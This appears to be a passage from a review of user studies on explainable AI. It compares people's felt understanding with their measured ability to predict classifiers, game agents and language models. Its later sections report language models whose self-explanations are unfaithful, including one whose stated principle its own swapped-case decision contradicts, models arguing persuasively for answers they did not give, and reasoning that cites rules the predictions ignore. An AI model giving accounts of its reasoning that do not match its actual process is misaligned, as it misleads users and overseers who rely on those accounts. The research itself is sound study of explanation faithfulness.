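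The gain takes no account of how people feel. To bring that in, researchers can ask participants how confident they are in their predictions, as a percentage, and calculate the *calibration gap*:

calibration gap = average confidence − average accuracy

The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means that people are overconfident on average: they expect to do better than they do. Confidence and accuracy must be on the same scale, so researchers can't calculate the gap from an Explanation Satisfaction or SIPA score, because subtracting 70% accuracy from a rating of 5 out of 7 is meaningless.

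The correlation between ratings and accuracy shows whether the people who feel surest are also those who predict best. If c and a are one person's confidence and accuracy, and C and A are the group's averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(c − C)(a − A) ÷ √[Σ(c − C)² × Σ(a − A)²]

where Σ means adding up over everyone in the group. It runs from −1 to 1. Because it depends only on where people stand relative to one another, it works with any rating scale.

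Suppose that four people state their confidence and then take a prediction test. The table gives two possible sets of results.

| | Confidence (%) | Accuracy, set A (%) | Accuracy, set B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Person 2 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Person 3 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Person 4 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Average | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| Calibration gap | | 0 | 10 points |
| Correlation | | −0.45 | 1 |

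In set A, average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, so the calibration gap is 0. The four people's confidence differs from the average by −15, −5, 5 and 15, and their accuracy by 5, −5, 5 and −5. The products of each person's two differences add up to −100. The squares add up to 500 for confidence and 100 for accuracy, so the correlation is −100 ÷ √(500 × 100), or about −0.45. The calibration gap is 0 only because person 1 is underconfident by 20 points and person 4 is overconfident by 20, and these errors cancel.

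In set B everyone is overconfident by 10 points, so the gap is 10. But because the difference is the same for everyone, confidence rises in step with accuracy and the correlation is 1. A researcher could rank these people by accuracy from their confidence alone, even though they all overstate their accuracy.

The calibration gap and the correlation can change independently. Adding five points to everyone's confidence would widen the gap by five points but leave the correlation unchanged, because each person's confidence would stay the same distance from the average. If persons 3 and 4 in set A had the two scores of 80% and persons 1 and 2 had the scores of 70%, the gap would still be 0 but the correlation would rise to 0.89. Neither number shows whether an explanation helped, because the people in set B might have predicted the model just as well before they saw one.

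Random error in the ratings or the test scores pulls a correlation towards zero, so a weak correlation may mean that people judge themselves badly or that the ratings or the test were unreliable. By the standard formula, the expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.4. Small groups add more uncertainty. With fifty people, about the size of each of Baer and colleagues' groups, a true correlation of zero will often appear as 0.2 or −0.2.

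### Whether prediction is too narrow a test

Block and Ragan warn that a prediction test may not show whether a person knows why a model behaves as it does. If so, the test may be too narrow to measure understanding, so Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting it. Their other suggestions include asking users to justify each prediction, explain why something else would not happen, or find errors planted in an explanation. Because these answers take time to analyse, Hoffman and colleagues suggest collecting them from only ten or twelve participants. If the participants with better accounts of the system also perform better, later studies can rely on performance alone.

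Another complaint is that prediction is not what explanations are for. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) reports an argument by Buçinca and colleagues that neither ratings nor tests of people's mental models predict how well a person and an AI will decide together. On this view, researchers should measure joint decisions directly if they want to know whether explanations improve them. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already described such tests, such as having doctors diagnose patients with the model's help. These tests are the most realistic but also the most expensive, because they take up experts' time.

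Baer and colleagues accept that no single ability fully captures understanding, but they call prediction a minimal requirement. They argue that if an explanation cannot help people predict what a simple classifier will do in a controlled task, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

The inference from prediction to decisions is the weakest part of this reply. A radiologist might see from a heatmap that a network had relied on a printed label in the corner of a scan, and rightly overrule it, without being able to predict its next output. Failing a prediction test therefore does not show that an explanation is useless. But if the test avoids the three traps and asks questions that a person could answer, failure is evidence against the narrower claim that the explanation taught people how the model behaves. That is usually what people mean when they say they now understand a model.

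## User studies of explanations for classifiers

Most tests of this kind have used classifiers, because participants can easily name a category and experimenters can easily score the answer. Participants' ratings of their own understanding have usually been a poor guide to how well they predict the classifier's output. In a few studies the ratings did match prediction accuracy, and those studies give some idea of when to trust a rating.

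### Early results

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. For a small neural network that classified film reviews, none of the five clearly helped people predict its output on new reviews. According to Schuff and colleagues' account of the study, participants' ratings of the explanations also did not indicate whether they would then predict the network's output correctly.

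Buçinca and colleagues (2020) reported a similar problem among people making decisions with an AI's help in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. According to Schuff and colleagues, users could prefer and trust one interface even though they performed better with another. A designer who relied on those preferences would have chosen the worse interface.

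*Explain, Edit, and Understand* found no statistically reliable gain from explanations, even though participants spent 90 minutes with a classifier that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and tried about 225 versions of the reviews on it. People can spot fake reviews only about 60% of the time, against almost 90% for the classifiers, so common sense was little help in predicting the outputs. Participants who worked with a linear model predicted 53.1% of its outputs without explanations and 54.5% after seeing the weight it gave to each word. With BERT, a neural network that processes text, they predicted 57.1% without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with four different kinds of explanation.

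### Ratings before and after a test

Chromik and colleagues measured felt understanding up to five times per person, so their loan study shows when the feeling weakens. The participants were 107 crowd workers, who took part online and alone, and 40 people from a university mailing list, whom a researcher supervised by video call. Both groups studied the same random forest of 100 decision trees, which used seven facts about each loan applicant, such as credit history and number of dependents.

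The red and blue shading represented *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 as a fair way to divide joint winnings among players. In the loan study, the players are the facts about an applicant, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's estimated risk and the starting value of 32%. The shares always add up to exactly this difference, so if the model puts someone's risk at 20%, they total −12 percentage points. They describe only that applicant. When facts interact, the method divides the effect of the interaction among their shares, so the same fact can matter a great deal for one applicant and hardly at all for another. Some participants who thought aloud formed rules such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" and missed that another fact, such as gender, also mattered.

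On the researchers' scale for rating understanding, 1 meant that people could name the facts the model used and what it predicted, 4 meant that they understood which facts mattered more than others, and 7 meant that they understood the effect of particular values and how those values interact. The online group first spent about five minutes with 16 loan requests and the model's estimates, without shading. Both groups then explored the shaded table, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked overall, answered eight prediction questions and saw their answers next to the model's. Participants rated their understanding after each step.

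| Step just completed | Online (107 people) | Supervised (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw estimates without shading | 4.33 | not included |
| Explored the shaded table | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Wrote an explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answered the prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Saw their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Writing an explanation lowered the ratings of 19 of the 40 supervised participants by at least a point. It did the same for only 27 of the 107 online participants, and their average rating hardly changed. Answering the prediction questions did not reliably lower ratings in either group, presumably because people couldn't easily tell which of their answers were wrong until the answers were marked. After seeing their results, 18 of the supervised participants and 72 of the online participants lowered their ratings. This was the only step that reliably lowered ratings in the online group.

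Rozenblit and Keil think that people discover the gaps in their knowledge by explaining. If so, people may have to put effort into an explanation to find those gaps. The supervised participants spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing, and the online participants spent 6.7. But the supervised participants also had a researcher watching and came from a university mailing list, so the comparison does not show whether effort, being watched or the kind of participant made the difference.

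The supervised participants answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on average and the online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. In six questions, people had to place an applicant's estimated risk in one of five bands, each about 20 percentage points wide. In the other two, they picked the applicant with the highest or lowest estimate out of three. Wrong answers were often close. Supervised participants missed by 1.07 bands on average and online participants by 1.22, compared with 1.7 expected from guessing.

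Nobody took the test before seeing the shading, so these scores cannot measure simulation gain. They also do not prove that a rating of 4.75 was much too high, because someone can know that credit history matters more than education, which is roughly what a 4 means, and still put an applicant in the wrong band. There is better evidence that online participants overrated themselves: after seeing their results, they lowered their ratings even when they had five of the eight answers right, while supervised participants with four right did not. The online group had apparently expected higher scores, although they had spent less than half as long exploring the table as the supervised group.

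### Heatmaps in the wrong place

The loan study used one kind of explanation, so it could not show whether felt understanding depends on how good the explanation is. Baer and colleagues varied the quality of explanations for their simulated classifier, which sorted curves by whether a particular stretch held a peak or a valley. They recruited 200 people in Britain and the United States with at least a bachelor's degree and divided them into four groups. The groups saw heatmaps that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the decisive stretch, with the rest of the highlighting on the neighbouring part of the curve. Each person predicted the class of 20 practice curves, learning the answer after each one, and then of 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

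| Heatmap correctness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was reliably lower with 70% and 55% correct heatmaps than with fully correct ones. The difference between 100% and 85% could have been due to chance, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves, while many of the others stayed near chance. With the two worst sets of heatmaps, nobody correctly predicted more than 15. Displacing the heatmaps thus reduced the number of people who caught on, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

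Felt understanding fell by only about a third, while accuracy fell almost to chance. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% correctness, 40% and 37% agreed. These two groups included about 38 people who agreed, none of whom got more than 15 answers right. A displaced heatmap looks exactly like a correct one, and people may form a coherent idea of the wrong feature from it.

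Participants rated five statements on topics such as understanding and helpfulness. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.83, but averaged over the four groups, no statement correlated with accuracy above 0.24. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, the correlations with accuracy were higher, between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups they were mostly near zero, apart from 0.25 and 0.22 for helpfulness in the 85% and 55% groups. Within the group with fully correct heatmaps, the correlations were 0.21 to 0.33 among the good predictors, who predicted at least 16 curves, and −0.15 to 0.10 among the rest. The researchers had not planned these comparisons and treat them as exploratory.

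The correlations near zero are weak evidence that people with bad explanations cannot judge themselves, because luck made any other result unlikely in two of the groups. On 20 two-way questions, luck alone moves a person's score by about 11 percentage points either way. Scores in the groups at 70% and 55% correctness had standard deviations of only 13.1 and 12.5 points, so if the answers were independent of one another, roughly 70% to 80% of the variance came from luck, which ratings cannot predict. The group at 85% gives better evidence, because luck accounts for only about a third of the variance there, and most of the correlations were still near zero. Even so, 51 people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

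People's descriptions of the rule were a better sign of ability than their self-ratings, though an imperfect one. Of the 14 people with fully correct heatmaps who named the rule, 12 were among the 23 good predictors, so naming it was fair evidence that someone could predict. The other 11 good predictors did not name it, which makes failure to name the rule weak evidence of inability. Over 20 people across the four groups wrote only about the coloured areas, not the shape of the curve, which suggests that they had not understood what the heatmap was for.

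### Feeling able to predict

A person who agrees that they "understand how the AI works" may be thinking of something other than prediction. Schuff and colleagues therefore built their scale around *perceived system predictability*, which they define as the degree to which users feel able to predict how a system behaves. Because prediction tests measure that same ability, this self-rating should be the most likely to track predictive success.

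The researchers started with 60 candidate statements and cut them to six after expert reviews, interviews and a trial with 200 people. Two of the six concern predictability overall, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Two concern whether the person has seen enough of the system, and the last two concern whether there is a pattern and whether the person can tell the reasons for the system's decisions. The researchers separated these because people can be unable to predict a system for different reasons. For example, someone may know everything about a die and still be unable to predict the next roll. In the trial, each participant judged one of five versions of a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes, and the version they saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. The scale can therefore measure how predictable a system is, at least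 when participants have no opinion about the right answers.

The researchers then gave the scale to another 200 crowd workers, using a working classifier that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative. The classifier added up a fixed score for each word and was not a neural network, so an explanation that displayed those scores was faithful by construction. It made errors that a careful person could learn to predict. For example, it judged "I do not like it!" negative but "I don't like it!" positive, because it handled contractions differently. Participants saw 20 reviews with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 20 new sentences, half of which it got wrong.

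Six groups of 25 people saw no explanation, a heatmap of scores over the words, or a bar chart of the same scores, with or without a box for trying their own sentences. The researchers added medium random noise to the classifier for another group of 25 and high noise for a final group of 25, and neither group received explanations. Some example reviews appeared twice so that people could notice if the output changed.

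The explanation's format affected how well participants felt they could predict, but had no reliable effect on their accuracy. People who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict than people who saw bar charts, although both formats showed the same information. The difference was about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale among those who did not use the box. The noise lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model, but participants felt just as able to predict and so did not notice that they had become worse at it.

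The finding that format did not affect accuracy is less certain than the finding that noise had an effect. Among people who did not use the box, the model estimates a simulation gain of 4 percentage points for bar charts and 5 for heatmaps. The study is too small to confirm or rule out gains of this size.

Across the 200 participants, the correlation between feeling able to predict the system and predicting it accurately was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. But when the researchers modelled accuracy using several variables, including trust in the system, noise and time taken, people who felt better able to predict were moderately more accurate, and this association was reliable. Schuff and colleagues point out that their statistical model, unlike the analyses in earlier studies, allowed for curved relationships. Their figures suggest another explanation, that trust masks the link.

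People who felt better able to predict the classifier also tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.56. Among people who trusted it equally, those who felt better able to predict it usually did predict it better. But among people who felt equally able to predict it, those who trusted it more predicted it worse, perhaps because they expected it to be right and it was wrong on half of the test sentences. Since the feeling and trust tended to go together, these two tendencies roughly cancelled in the group as a whole.

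A simplified calculation with only these three quantities, all on a common scale, shows how this can happen:

raw correlation = link between feeling and accuracy at equal trust + (link between trust and accuracy at equal feeling × correlation between feeling and trust)

0.05 ≈ 0.20 + (−0.27 × 0.56)

The 0.05 and the 0.56 are measured. The other two values are invented for illustration, because the fitted relationships are curves and no single number describes them.

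With a raw correlation of 0.05, a person's rating alone is nearly useless for judging that person's accuracy. The adjusted result suggests that the feeling of understanding contains some information about ability, which a researcher could extract by also measuring trust. Schuff and colleagues also found that the feeling predicted accuracy while accuracy did not predict the feeling, but this is weak evidence about which causes which. An ordinary linear regression that adjusts for the same variables would give equally strong evidence in both directions, so the difference probably comes from how the models fitted their curves.

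### Confidence in each answer

A single rating at the end of a study cannot show whether people know which of their answers are right. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people for a confidence rating with every answer. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agents were neural networks that played the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a moment in the game with an explanation of what the agent was doing and were asked which of the four goals it was pursuing. Someone who knows an agent's goal can anticipate much of what it will do, although naming the goal is not the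 same as predicting the next move, and an agent is not a classifier.

Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. One was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. Another was a chart and description of the rewards it predicted over the next 40 steps. The other two concerned only the next move: a sentence naming it, and a heatmap of the parts of the screen that most influenced that move. After each set of questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

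| Explanation | Correct answers (25% by guessing) | Rated understanding (1–5) | Answers given with confidence | Correct among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 | 68% | 57% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 45% | 37% |
| Sentence naming the next move | 28.7% | 3.50 | 55% | 28% |
| Heatmap of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 | 47% | 24% |

"With confidence" covers answers that participants marked as confident or very confident. Participants rated the sentence naming the next move almost as helpful as the video, but they did little better than guessing with it. They rated the expected rewards least helpful but did second best with them, mostly because of one goal, losing a life. Only the agent with that goal had negative expected rewards, so the sign revealed its goal. Participants identified it about half the time but stayed near chance on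 the other three. With the heatmap, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, so participants were misreading it in a consistent way.

Confidence tracked accuracy only with the video explanation. With it, people were right on 31% of the answers they were unconfident about, 49% of neutral ones, 56% of confident ones and 60% of very confident ones. (They also got four of their five very unconfident answers right, but five is too few to draw a conclusion from.) With the sentence explanation, 21% of very confident answers were right, a lower share than at any other confidence level. Towers and colleagues conclude that people were generally overconfident. People who do no better than guessing have no good reason to be confident in half their answers. The agents sometimes did badly at their own goals, which may have made some of them hard to identify from any explanation.

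### Measuring only the feeling

Many researchers measure understanding only by asking people to rate it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked whether written commentary helps people make sense of the charts and heatmaps that XAI methods produce. They had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of seven of these images, on subjects including credit risk, bike rentals and defects in circuit boards. They then showed 128 people recruited online every image both with and without the text, and each time had them rate their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works." With the text, average agreement rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and average trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

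The study is careful in other respects. The researchers registered their plan in advance, varied the order of the two conditions and repeated the analysis on the 75 people who passed all the attention and honesty checks. But they never asked anyone to predict an output, and they acknowledge that their design could not measure people's mental models objectively. The text very likely helped people read the images, because it told them what the colours meant, but it is less clear whether it helped them understand the models. For example, the commentary on the circuit boards added that heatmaps like this one had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That is a reason to trust the system and may make people feel that they understand it, but it doesn't explain how the network decides.

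An increase of 0.35 points is consistent with better understanding, but we would also expect it if the text merely sounded clear. In the experiment with displaced heatmaps, around 40% of the people given nearly useless explanations agreed with a very similar statement. A few prediction questions, such as whether the model would forecast more or fewer bike rentals on a colder day, would have helped separate these possibilities.

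### When ratings and accuracy agree

In some studies, felt and tested understanding have improved together. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 crowd workers to judge whether people earned more than $100,000 a year, with help from a model made of many decision trees. They report that explanations significantly improved both participants' own ratings of their understanding and their results when the researchers tested it. The explanations may have been easy to use because the task depends mostly on common sense and the model used eight familiar facts, such as age, education and occupation. Even when both averages rise, the people who felt the greatest improvement may not be those who improved most.

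The same paper describes an earlier study by Wang and Yin. In that study, explanations of single outputs improved people's tested understanding, while overviews of the whole model raised their ratings of their own understanding, so a designer who judged by ratings would have favoured the overviews.

For individuals and single answers, felt understanding matched predictive success when the explanation contained usable information. Ratings correlated with accuracy among people who saw fully correct heatmaps. Confidence tracked accuracy with the video, the only one of the four explanations in the Ms. Pac-Man study that clearly helped people for every goal. Perhaps people can tell when they have understood something, but not when there was nothing to understand. The reason may instead be statistical. When an explanation teaches nobody anything, differences in score are mostly luck, so neither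 ratings nor confidence can match them.

Both may be true. In either case, the main sign that people given poor explanations misjudged their understanding is their persistently high ratings, more than the weak correlations. This limits how useful ratings are in practice. A rating is some indication of a person's ability if the explanation is good, but Baer and colleagues note that users normally cannot check whether their explanation is correct. Someone who feels they understand a model therefore cannot tell whether they are like the participants who saw accurate heatmaps or those who saw displaced ones.

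Fewer studies provide evidence that explanations fail to improve prediction than that people overrate themselves. The loan study and the experiments with displaced heatmaps and Ms. Pac-Man had no test without explanations, so they could not measure a simulation gain. The experiments that included such a test were small. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, the largest estimated gain was 3.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −2.0 to 8.8. Such results make large gains unlikely for the methods and models tested, but modest gains remain possible. Correct heatmaps beat badly displaced ones by about 15 points, so an explanation can contain information that people use to predict.

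People can also learn something from an explanation that a prediction test misses. In the same experiment on hotel reviews, participants were asked to edit reviews to make the classifier, BERT, less confident in its original answer, without changing what the reviews said about the hotel. This is close to what Ylikoski calls control. The researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT, then showed some participants the weight it gave to each word and the 20 words it associated most strongly with each category. When these participants later edited reviews without explanations, they reduced BERT's confidence by 23.6 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 points for people who had never seen an explanation. They changed BERT's answer on 31.6% of the reviews, compared with 12.4%.

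Yet they predicted BERT's answers correctly 55.7% of the time, no better than the comparison group's 57.1%. Someone can learn that certain words push BERT towards "fake", and use those words, without being able to work out the combined effect of everything else in a review.

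## User studies of language models' explanations of themselves

Someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave an answer can ask it. The reply is easier to read than a heatmap and can include things that shading cannot show, such as a rule or an exception. Methods such as LIME and Shapley values probe a model from outside and calculate scores from its outputs, whereas a language model writes its explanation as it writes everything else, by choosing one likely word after another. Nothing in that process checks the explanation against the computation that produced the answer.

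Researchers collect these explanations in two ways. A *chain-of-thought* explanation is reasoning the model writes before it answers, and a *post-hoc* explanation is a justification it writes afterward. Chain-of-thought text can influence the answer, because the model processes its earlier words as it writes later ones, but the text may still omit other influences on the answer.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables of labelled examples and had it classify new rows. In its reasoning, the model either wrote that it would guess or gave decision rules that its predictions did not follow. The model does badly at this task when tables have many columns, so the finding does not show how common such mismatches are in other tasks.

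### A question and its follow-ups

Most later studies borrow their test from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which applied counterfactual simulation to explanations in ordinary sentences. The researchers first asked GPT-4 a yes-or-no question, such as "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. Language models then wrote ten related questions that the explanation seemed to settle, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. Three people recruited online worked out what GPT-4 would answer if it stuck to its explanation. In this case that answer was yes, but GPT-4 answered no when the researchers asked it.

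The recruits judged that the explanations settled about 59% of the follow-up questions. On those questions, their predictions matched GPT-3.5's answers about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT-4, they matched 81% of the time with chain-of-thought explanations and 84% with post-hoc ones. But nobody predicted the answers without an explanation, so the simulation gain can't be calculated from these figures. A person who knew only that GPT-4 had answered yes about the BLT might have done nearly as well.

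The explanations did at least affect what people would predict. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, predictions based on that justification matched the model's answers only 38% of the time, compared with 83% for its normal explanations. The model could therefore argue for either answer, and a reader who saw only its argument for the one it had not chosen would have been badly misled.

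The researchers also asked people how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent. They compared four explanations for each question and found almost no correlation, about 0.01, between plausibility and how well the explanation predicted the model's other answers. Different raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.39, so those ratings were not just noise. The prediction scores were noisier because each rested on about six usable questions, so the study could have missed a weak correlation but probably not a strong one. This matters because companies train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer, which rewards explanations that read well whether or not they help anyone predict the model.

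### Twenty-eight people predict GPT-4

Hong and Roth added the missing comparison. Their 28 participants were volunteers, from undergraduates to doctoral students. Most used language models often, but only two knew explainable AI in depth. The researchers wrote or generated seven follow-ups to each of 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered. For example, GPT-4 had answered that you could not replace the pins in a bowling lane with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars, and one follow-up was whether you could if someone modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

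For each follow-up, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could predict GPT-4's answer, guessed whether it would be yes or no, and wrote a sentence or two about why. They did this first without explanations and then with them. According to the explanation for the Oscars, pins and awards have different purposes, shapes and weights, and using the Oscars as pins would damage them.

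Average confidence rose from 3.21, just above "moderately confident", to 4.38, between "confident" and "very confident". Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The researchers scored 700 predictions in each phase, 100 for each type of follow-up, so the gain is about 15 more correct answers.

| Type of follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
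| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Reverses a condition in the question | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Adds facts as context | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaces a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Strengthens or weakens a word such as "all" | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| All types | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

With 100 predictions per question type, chance alone can easily shift a difference by six points, so the table does not show which questions explanations help with. The overall gain is also uncertain, with a range of roughly −3 to +7 points if we treat the answers as independent. These figures do not support Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations measurably improve people's accuracy. The rise in confidence is much clearer. A calibration gap can't be calculated from ratings of 1 to 5, but people who call themselves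 confident about a yes-or-no question presumably expect to be right more than 63% of the time.

The type of question affected participants' accuracy much more than the explanations did. When a follow-up reversed a condition, as with the modified Oscars, participants did worse than guessing. The guidelines had said that reversed conditions might lead to the opposite answer, which would have misled participants whenever GPT-4 kept its original answer. The explanations seldom helped, because they were about the original conditions. One participant noticed that an explanation depended on "all conditions" aligning, saw that the follow-up had changed them, and was left unsure.

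Participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they contained a rule that also covered the follow-up. Other explanations led people away from a correct guess. For example, one participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The comparison was relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer.

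Confidence may have risen for reasons other than the explanations. Everyone first made predictions without explanations, and they seem to have seen the same follow-up questions again in the second phase. People may feel surer about a question the second time they see it, or after an hour's practice at the task. As in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, no comparison group answered twice without explanations. The guidelines also described the explanation as GPT-4's reasoning about the follow-up question, but the example screen showed its reasoning about the original question, ending with "So the answer is no." Anyone who believed the guidelines had good reason to feel confident and to copy that answer. The paper also reports only average confidence for each phase, so readers can't tell whether people were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

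### Language models as observers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. An observer saw a model's decision on one case and predicted its decision on another that differed in at most two facts. Most of these cases came from real datasets. Explanations improved the observers' predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

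Observers already predicted 64% to 75% of the decisions without explanations, which limited how much they could improve. The researchers therefore also report the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = simulation gain ÷ (100% − accuracy without the explanation)

For Qwen 3 32B, the explanations raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain of about 10.3 of a possible 28.8 points, or 36%. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

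The observers, however, were five other language models. They did not rate their confidence, and the only confidence the paper discusses is that of the models being explained. The paper therefore provides no evidence about felt understanding and does not contradict the rise in human confidence that Hong and Roth found. The accuracy results do differ, since the human gain of 2 points is smaller than the gain for any of the 18 models. Only the three smallest of those gains fall within the human gain's range of roughly −3 to +7 points. Both results can be right, because the observers and the tasks were different. A short list of facts describes each patient or employee, so an explanation that names the decisive facts comes close to giving a rule, whereas GPT-4's answer about Oscars could depend on almost anything it had learned.

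How much an explanation helped also depended on the observer. The two strongest observers gained about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. All five tended to expect a model's decision to change when it did not. Among cases where the decision stayed the same, explanations reduced the rate of this mistake from 17–39% to 12–20%. People may not share this tendency, in which case they would benefit less from having it corrected.

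Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The substitutes achieved roughly nine-tenths of the normalised gain from the models' own explanations. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 31.7% with substitutes and 35.9% with the models' own explanations. The researchers see the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But since the substitutes did nearly as well, most of the benefit came from a sensible argument for the decision, which another capable model could have written.

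Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would carry on again.

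If models predicted in the same way as people, researchers could use them in place of people in user studies, which are slow and expensive. The evidence that they do is mixed. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges about as well as they agreed with one another. But when Hong and Roth ran their test on both models and people, the models' predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time. Explanations improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 30 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15, but people's by only 2.

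Part of the reason is that the models could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed on 57% of questions without GPT-4's explanations and on 91% with them, but its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had been forced to guess every time, as people were, it would have got some of the remaining questions right without an explanation, and the gain would have been smaller. Much of its gain therefore came from guessing more often, an effect that showed up in the human participants as confidence instead.

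Language models used as observers can also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, observers that knew only the task and the category names scored above 70%, even though the classifier was wrong on half of the test cases. They evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions, and telling them to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", an "explanation" that only revealed the names beat every real explanation method. The observers could then sort the texts themselves, without learning anything more about how the classifier worked.

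The gains may also shrink outside tables of facts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes in responses to open-ended requests. Explanations from two Qwen models gave five observers, ranging from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, no advantage over reading the conversation alone. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the model's behaviour.

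The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps an observer predict a model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the observer was GPT-5 mini, which predicted how three other models would answer questions about a passage. Chain-of-thought reasoning improved its exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, and post-hoc explanations by only 3 to 4. Pointing to the sentence that had most influenced an answer added 10 to 17 points, while more fluent text that a language model wrote from the same kind of evidence added about 2. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24 points and of the other two models by 18 on average, so much of its value came from information about the passage.

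### Reading a model's reasoning

Many newer models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and readers may take these for a record of how the model reached its conclusion. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a passage affected later ones.

In one study, researchers used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 had written for 15 grade-school maths problems. To find out whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then gave 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked a sentence in the reasoning and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick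 the earlier sentence whose removal would have changed the later one. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin. The best scorers earned a bonus.

In one problem, a shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. DeepSeek-R1 worked out a total of $64 and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this doubt depended on the sentence that calculated the discounted price, but it depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight on to give the total.

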